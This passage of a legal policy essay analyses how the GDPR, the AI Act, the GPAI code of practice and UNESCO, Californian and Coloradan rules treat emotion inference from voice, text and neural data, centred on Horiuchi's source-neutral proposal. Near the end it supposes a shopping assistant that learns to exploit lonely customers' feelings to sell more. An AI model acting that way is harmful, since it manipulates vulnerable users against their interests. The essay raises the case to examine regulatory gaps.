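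The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in February 2026. According to Lexgo, they feared it would encourage companies to arrange their processing to escape the GDPR. The Cypriot presidency agreed in its June note that the definition should stay as it was, partly to ensure "consistency across EU legislation". It also warned that a test based on each organisation's capabilities would fragment the GDPR's application and make supervision more complex. The identification condition raises similar concerns because it would make the AI Act's scope depend on each emotion model's capabilities.

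The presidency's alternative does not entirely remove the problem of the analytics firm, which could still try to rely on its proposed Article 29a. That article deals with pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and similar details with codes. Following a judgment of the Court of Justice, it would confirm that pseudonymisation can sometimes make people unidentifiable to the recipient of the data.

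The presidency's list of Digital Omnibus amendments contains no new definition of biometric data, but it includes an exception to Article 9 for biometric verification, such as unlocking a phone with one's face. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the two authorities welcomed this exception where the verification tools remain under the person's sole control. The exception would not help the anger scorer, which does not verify identity and does not need an exception to Article 9. But it reflects the view that even identification can be fairly safe when the person controls it, which is another reason not to treat the ability to identify as a measure of risk.

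The presidency's text also contains an exception for special category data that remain in AI systems during development. It covers only "incidental and residual processing", for example if a developer collected recordings for another purpose and some callers mentioned an illness. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had recommended such an exception. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's version would weaken the protection of sensitive data, including inferred data. Latvia warned in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) that an exception for one technology could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. If emotion data were added to the list in Article 9, the exception would hardly help developers of emotion recognition, because emotion labels are the main content of their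 training data.

Such an addition has little chance in the current negotiations. The presidency wrote that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core concepts. That position also makes a narrower Article 9 less likely. The Commission had considered changing the approach to special category data but dropped the idea before publishing its proposal, and the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). A later reform may be a better time to align the two laws, since the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* mention streamlining definitions across digital laws as a possible next step.

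The position that the Council of the EU announced on 21 October keeps the existing definition of personal data (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that it also contains safeguards for the use of sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training. Members of Parliament had presented a first draft report in July (Tar, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*, 2026), but Parliament had not agreed on its position when the Council announced its own. Negotiations between the two cannot begin until it does.

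## Whether the same gap recurs for text and general-purpose models

Suppose the electricity company moves complaints from the telephone to a chat window. A language model reads what each customer types and gives the supervisor an anger score, as the voice software did before. The supervisor uses the score in the same way, but the software now analyses only the content of the messages, not anyone's voice or behaviour. That content is probably not biometric data under either law, so the software would not count as an emotion recognition system under the AI Act.

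This gap resembles the one in the GDPR but has a different cause. The GDPR's rule on biometric data doesn't apply to the voice software because the company isn't using voices to identify anyone, while the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't apply to the chat software because text isn't biometric data. Yet in both cases, the customer is affected by the inference that she is angry.

A transcribed telephone call is a harder case. One module measures the caller's voice to transcribe the words, and a language model infers anger from the transcript. The system as a whole probably doesn't infer anger from biometric data, since the anger score would be the same if the caller had typed those words. An authority could still argue that it does, because the Commission would assess the modules together. But if the transcript also recorded shouting and long pauses, and the language model took them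 into account, the score would depend on the voice.

### Four legal triggers

A trigger is the fact that makes a rule apply. Four triggers in the GDPR and the AI Act matter here, and each fails to cover some inferences about emotion.

| Trigger | Where the law uses it | Emotion inferences it misses |
|---|---|---|
| What the data can do | GDPR, definition of biometric data | Those drawn from words, or from bodily features too crude to identify anyone |
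| What data the system uses | AI Act, definition of an emotion recognition system | Those drawn from words, purchases or browsing |
| What the system is intended for | AI Act, the same definition and the high-risk list | Those made by products sold for another purpose |
| What the model can do | AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Those made by smaller models, and most everyday ones made by advanced models |

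The definition of an emotion recognition system requires both biometric data and the purpose of inferring emotions or intentions. The chat software is meant to infer them but can fall outside the definition because it doesn't use biometric data. A voice assistant can also fall outside it, since it may process biometric data for some other purpose.

Other entries in the AI Act's high-risk list specify a use but not a type of input. They include recruitment, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and evaluating emergency calls. An AI system that set life insurance premiums by looking for signs of anxiety in applicants' emails would therefore be high-risk, even though it analysed only text. The gap for text is widest in activities that the list doesn't mention, such as handling complaints about electricity bills.

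The GDPR still applies to the chat software because the messages and scores relate to identifiable customers. NAIH's main objections to Budapest Bank's system would also apply, since none depended on customers speaking rather than typing.

### What a model can infer from writing

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Peters and Matz of how well language models can judge people's personalities from their writing. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 old Facebook status updates per person, asked for estimates of five personality traits, and compared these with the users' own answers to a personality questionnaire. The average correlation was .29, ranging from .22 to .33 across traits. Accuracy also varied with the number of updates and the user's age and gender.

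To see how weak a correlation of .29 is, suppose an employer uses such estimates to pick out the half of applicants who are less emotionally stable. If estimates and self-reports both follow a bell curve, the share of those applicants whose own answers also put them in that half is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. With *r* = .29, the share is about 59%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. That is far too weak for a decision about one applicant, but it could still be worth something to an advertiser choosing between two messages for millions of people.

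GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the study is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can infer. The study also concerns lasting traits, whereas an anger score describes a passing state. Anger can be easier to find in text than personality, because a customer may state it directly, as in "I'm furious". It is harder to find in a polite complaint from someone who never writes so openly.

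Software can also infer mental states from data that are neither words nor measurements of the body. Horiuchi cites research by Balliu and colleagues, who predicted changes in the severity of people's depression from data that their smartphones collected in the background. The GDPR's special categories handle such data better than the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, because data that reveal depression are health data whether they come from a phone, a diary or a voice. Article 9 therefore already covers data that reveal mental illness, whatever their source, but it has no equivalent rule for anger or sadness.

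### The same score from different sources

Horiuchi's August 2026 article proposes a source-neutral rule for mental states in general. It starts from two cases in which an employer receives a score that classifies a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software computes the score from brain signals recorded by a wearable device in the first case, and from the applicant's writing and earlier online posts in the second. Horiuchi holds everything else constant, including the applicant, the form and accuracy of the score, the employer's decision and how long the employer keeps the data. The applicant faces the same obstacle in both cases, but the law may treat the two cases differently.

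Under EU law, the gap looks smaller for this pair than for the electricity company's customers. Recruitment is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so software intended to select applicants is high-risk whether it uses brain signals or posts. The difference comes from the ban on inferring emotions at work, which on the Commission's reading could cover the brain signals but not the posts. The ban might not cover the brain signals either, because emotional instability is a lasting disposition and a regulator would have to decide whether it counts as an emotion.

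Horiuchi's rule would apply when three conditions are met:

1. Technology produces or materially shapes some representation of a person, such as a score, a label, a profile or an alert.
2. Someone presents or treats the representation as evidence of how the person thinks, feels, remembers or intends, or of the person's psychological disposition.
3. The representation relates to an identified or identifiable person.

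The second condition, which matters most, depends on what the representation means to the people who use it, so a vendor couldn't escape the rule by calling an anger score an "engagement" score. The condition doesn't require the score to be accurate. Horiuchi stresses that a score covered by the rule isn't necessarily valid, and that poor evidence for a score may be a reason to exclude it from a decision.

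The duties would build up in stages. A company that sets up a system to infer mental states would first have duties about the input, such as giving notice and collecting only necessary data. Once the system produced a score, the company would also have duties about access, correction and transfer. Acting on the score would bring further duties. Horiuchi also wants companies to record the conditions that produced each score, so that an employer can't take a test designed for a clinic and assume it works for hiring.

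How strict the duties are depends on the use and on the power of whoever uses the score:

- **Tier 1** is the baseline. People must receive notice and a plain account of the system's limits, and must be able to stop the inference without losing an unrelated service.
- **Tier 2** applies to more intrusive or sensitive practices, such as continuous monitoring or passing on a mental-health inference. It adds tests of validity, explicit permission and a way to have errors corrected.
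- **Tier 3** applies if the score feeds into a major decision, if people can't realistically refuse, or if an error could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. It adds independent review and validation for the actual use.

Presumptively prohibited practices would include rejecting a job applicant because of a secretly inferred mental-health condition and using a device that changes someone's treatment without their consent in response to an inferred mental state.

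Horiuchi doesn't apply the tiers to a call centre, but the rules as written give the following results.

| Practice | Likely result under Horiuchi's proposal |
|---|---|
| An app on the user's phone picks songs to suit her mood | Tier 1 |
| The electricity company scores customers' anger, from voice or chat | Tier 1, or Tier 3 if customers have no other way to complain |
| The company uses anger scores to set agents' pay | Tier 3 |
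| An employer uses an instability score to select applicants | Tier 3, or presumptively prohibited if applicants don't know about it |

The proposal would treat voice and chat alike and impose few requirements on the song app, which the AI Act can't do with its present definition. But its requirements would be weaker than the AI Act's in some cases. The voice-based anger scorer would usually need only a plain description of its limits, whereas the AI Act will require appropriate accuracy and outside assessment in many cases. For agents, the Act bans what Tier 3 would allow with safeguards. Horiuchi responds that stronger existing rules should prevail, so the proposal works better as a supplement to the AI Act than as a replacement.

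A defender of rules based on the source could object that brain signals deserve special treatment because a device may enter the body or change what the brain does. Horiuchi accepts this and adds three variants to the original pair, one each for devices that are invasive (including implants), closely integrated with the body, or able to act on their own readings. Each variant brings extra duties, such as an emergency stop. The source would then still affect which duties apply, but would no longer determine whether any apply.

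Horiuchi describes the tiers and thresholds as a provisional legal design, and nobody has tested whether they would reduce harm. Terms such as "substantial disadvantage" would also give companies wide discretion to classify their own products favourably.

### A voice assistant that notices distress

An inference can fall outside the AI Act for reasons other than language. Suppose a company sells a voice assistant for answering questions, setting reminders and drafting messages. Its model processes sound directly and answers more gently when a user's voice shakes. The company knows the assistant can do this but doesn't mention it in its advertising.

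The company doesn't use the assistant's voice features to identify anyone, so Article 9 GDPR doesn't cover them as biometric data. Article 9 could still cover a stored note that a user seemed depressed. Under the AI Act, the features are biometric data if the user is identifiable, and whether the assistant is an emotion recognition system then depends on its intended purpose.

The assistant may still count as high-risk even if its advertisement doesn't mention distress. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission considers all the provider's materials, including contracts, usage policies and technical documentation. If they present a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats the system as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's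 capabilities. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or sales materials promote it.

This makes a system's capability relevant to a test that is supposed to depend on its purpose. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, but under the draft a foreseeable use can become an intended one if the provider fails to rule it out. Taken literally, this would make almost any advanced voice assistant high-risk unless its provider excluded emotion recognition clearly and everywhere. Most providers would presumably do so, so the main effect might be longer documentation.

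The European Commission is more cautious about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. According to the draft, language-based companions are not specifically high-risk, but any intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls would be. (The passage cites point 1(b) of Annex III, which covers biometric categorisation, probably by mistake for point 1(c), which covers emotion recognition.) The draft doesn't explain how this case-by-case approach fits the general rule that a provider must exclude high-risk uses.

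The Act can classify an AI companion differently depending on whether the user types or speaks. If a lonely user types that nobody would miss him, the companion can infer despair without becoming an emotion recognition system. If he says the same thing on a call, and the provider intends the companion to judge his mood from his voice, the companion is high-risk. The typed conversation may still reveal more, especially if it continues for months.

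The draft's section on elections suggests how a provider might keep its assistant outside the high-risk rules. According to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing the vote, such as a chatbot that gives users a clear refusal. A voice assistant could likewise refuse to tell a manager whether a colleague sounds anxious. But a refusal wouldn't stop the assistant from changing its own tone when it hears a shaking voice.

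The classification may also discourage useful features. If the company trained the assistant to recognise distress in users' voices and offer them a crisis line, it would have to document that function, which would make the assistant's purpose clear. Detecting distress only from words would avoid the high-risk rules, so the company might do that even if the voice gave better warning.

Responsibility can also move to the assistant's customers. Under Article 25(1) of the Act, a business that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. If the electricity company set the assistant to flag callers who sounded distressed, it would be responsible for testing and documenting that use. This closes part of the gap, but the electricity company probably knows much less about the model than the developer does. Horiuchi would have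 the developer document the model's general limits and the electricity company test it for use with callers.

### Do the duties for the most capable models help?

According to European Parliament Research, the AI Act regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built with it, such as the voice assistant. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

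Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice prepared by independent experts. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and its safety chapter as relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that every signatory must consider, and inferring emotions is not among them. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

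Harmful manipulation comes closest. The code defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions personalised targeting and long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. This description would cover a model that inferred when millions of users felt lonely and used those moments to change their political views, but not an assistant that noticed one user's distress and spoke more gently.

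Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists public mental health, privacy and discrimination as example areas. A provider could therefore decide to assess emotion inference. But small networks can also classify emotions, so the risk from an ordinary anger score is hardly specific to the most advanced models. The ability to discover someone's weaknesses over months of conversation would be a better candidate for assessment, and that ability may well increase as models improve.

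The code's rules on incidents are more concrete. A signatory that learns its model was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health must report it within 15 days. If a companion chatbot drove a distressed user to self-harm, that could lead to a report even if the chatbot had analysed only his text messages. But the report would come after the harm, and the duty doesn't cover the many cases in which a wrong inference loses someone money or denies them a fair hearing.

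The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since the same day, chatbots have had to disclose to users that they are AI. That duty covers text companions as well as voice assistants, but it doesn't require them to disclose when they are also assessing a user's mood.

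### UNESCO, California and Colorado

Lawmakers regulating neurotechnology face the same choice between protecting a source of data and protecting what people infer from it. Neurotechnology means devices that measure or influence the nervous system, such as EEG headbands and brain implants. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the recommendation isn't legally binding, though courts and regulators might cite it.

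The recommendation covers neural data and also non-neural data that allow someone to infer mental states. According to Horiuchi, paragraphs 85 and 86 ask governments to consider treating all these data as sensitive personal data. This is close to a source-neutral rule, and its wording seems broad enough to include text. However, a guide by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO gives only bodily examples of the non-neural data, namely eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. A government could regulate those signals but not emotion inference from messages, and believe it had followed the recommendation.

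According to the guide, UNESCO's recommendation allows employers to use neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them, and each worker must be free to opt in or out. The AI Act's ban on emotion inference at work has no exception for consent. The recommendation covers a wider range of data than the ban but is less strict, and employees may find it hard to refuse even when they formally can.

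California's law is narrower. Horiuchi reports that a 2024 amendment added neural data to the sensitive information that the state's consumer privacy law protects. The amendment defines neural data as information obtained by measuring nervous-system activity and expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. It therefore covers data from a headset that detects frustration from brain signals, but not frustration that software infers from chat messages, although other privacy rules may apply.

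Colorado added "biological data", including neural data, to the sensitive data covered by its privacy law. But Horiuchi notes that biological data must be used, or intended for use, "for identification purposes". This condition resembles the purpose test in Article 9(1) GDPR more than the capability test in Article 4(14). If a company uses a headset only to detect frustration, its data appear to fall outside the new category, even if they reveal a lot about the wearer's mind.

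Horiuchi's comparison understates this difference by grouping Colorado with California as states that protect measurements of the nervous system. The table shows how each law would treat a headset that infers frustration and software that infers it from messages.

| Rule | Headset that reads brain signals | Software that reads messages |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (not binding) | Covered | Probably covered |
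| California's neural-data amendment | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado's biological-data amendment | Covered only if used or intended for identification | Not covered |
| Article 9 GDPR | Not as biometric data, but perhaps as health data | Only if the messages reveal health or another listed matter |
| AI Act, emotion recognition | Covered if intended to infer emotions | Not covered |

Colorado's law has the same problem as the GDPR, so the problem is not limited to facial images or to Europe. The law names a new and intimate kind of data but leaves most uses of it unprotected because it adds a condition about identification. California's law has no such condition, but it covers only data from the nervous system, so, like the AI Act, it does not cover text.

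### Ordinary conversation and bare capability

A broader trigger could cover far more than anyone wants to regulate. People constantly judge each other's moods from their writing, and software increasingly helps them. A chatbot that apologises to an annoyed customer has in some sense inferred annoyance, and so has a writing assistant that suggests a softer reply. If both needed a risk assessment, the rule would be expensive to follow and would protect few people.

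A trigger based on capability alone would be wider still. Almost any advanced language model can label the mood of a message when asked. Peters and Matz used standard models and fixed prompts in their study, without a special personality detector. A capability trigger would apply the same rule to a model that a hospital uses to look for suicidal patients and to one that a software firm uses only to write code.

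Horiuchi replies that "General technical capability is insufficient". Someone must have configured the system to infer a mental state, or it must produce a representation that someone treats as evidence of one. The proposal expressly excludes ordinary text prediction, personalisation based only on people's stated choices, and judgements humans make without technical help. It would cover a spelling assistant only if the assistant's record of someone's writing became a personality or depression profile.

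This rule works well in clear cases. It does not cover the software firm's coding model, because nobody treats the model's output as evidence of how a programmer feels. It covers the electricity company's chat software because the supervisor acts on the anger score. Since the rule depends on what people do with inferences, the same model can be covered in one company and not in another.

The voice assistant is a harder case. It produces no score and has no instruction to detect distress, but it changes its answers when a user sounds upset. Horiuchi counts an "adaptive state" as a possible representation and accepts that a fleeting output can qualify if it guides an immediate action. On that basis, the assistant treats the shaking voice as evidence of distress whenever it answers more gently. But its answers are also ordinary text prediction, which Horiuchi excludes unless it has a mental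 meaning linked to a person. The proposal doesn't make clear which description should prevail.

If responding to a mood is enough to trigger the rule, nearly every good conversational model will fall under it as soon as an identifiable person uses it. Capability would then in effect be the trigger again, although Tier 1's duties are light enough to make this tolerable. If responding isn't enough, a company could benefit from a model's sensitivity to sadness without recording that it had inferred any. A shopping assistant might learn through training that lonely customers buy more when it sounds affectionate, even if its developers never used the word "lonely" and it never appeared in the logs.

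A workable compromise would apply the rule only when someone instructs a system to infer a mental state, or when the system stores, displays or passes on the result. The assistant could then answer gently without further duties, but the rule would cover a saved note that the user "seems depressed" or an alert to an employer. Regulators could check a product's instructions, memory and connections to other software, which is easier than deciding what a network has inferred internally.

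This narrower rule would not cover the shopping assistant, so the law would have to regulate its conduct directly. Horiuchi accepts that rules about activities should take priority where legislators can define the harmful act, and exploiting loneliness to sell things is easier to define than inferring loneliness. The AI Act already bans some manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities, whatever data a system uses. But inferring an emotion does not by itself breach those bans, and a company can use a mood score to harm people without manipulating them, for example by answering calm customers last.
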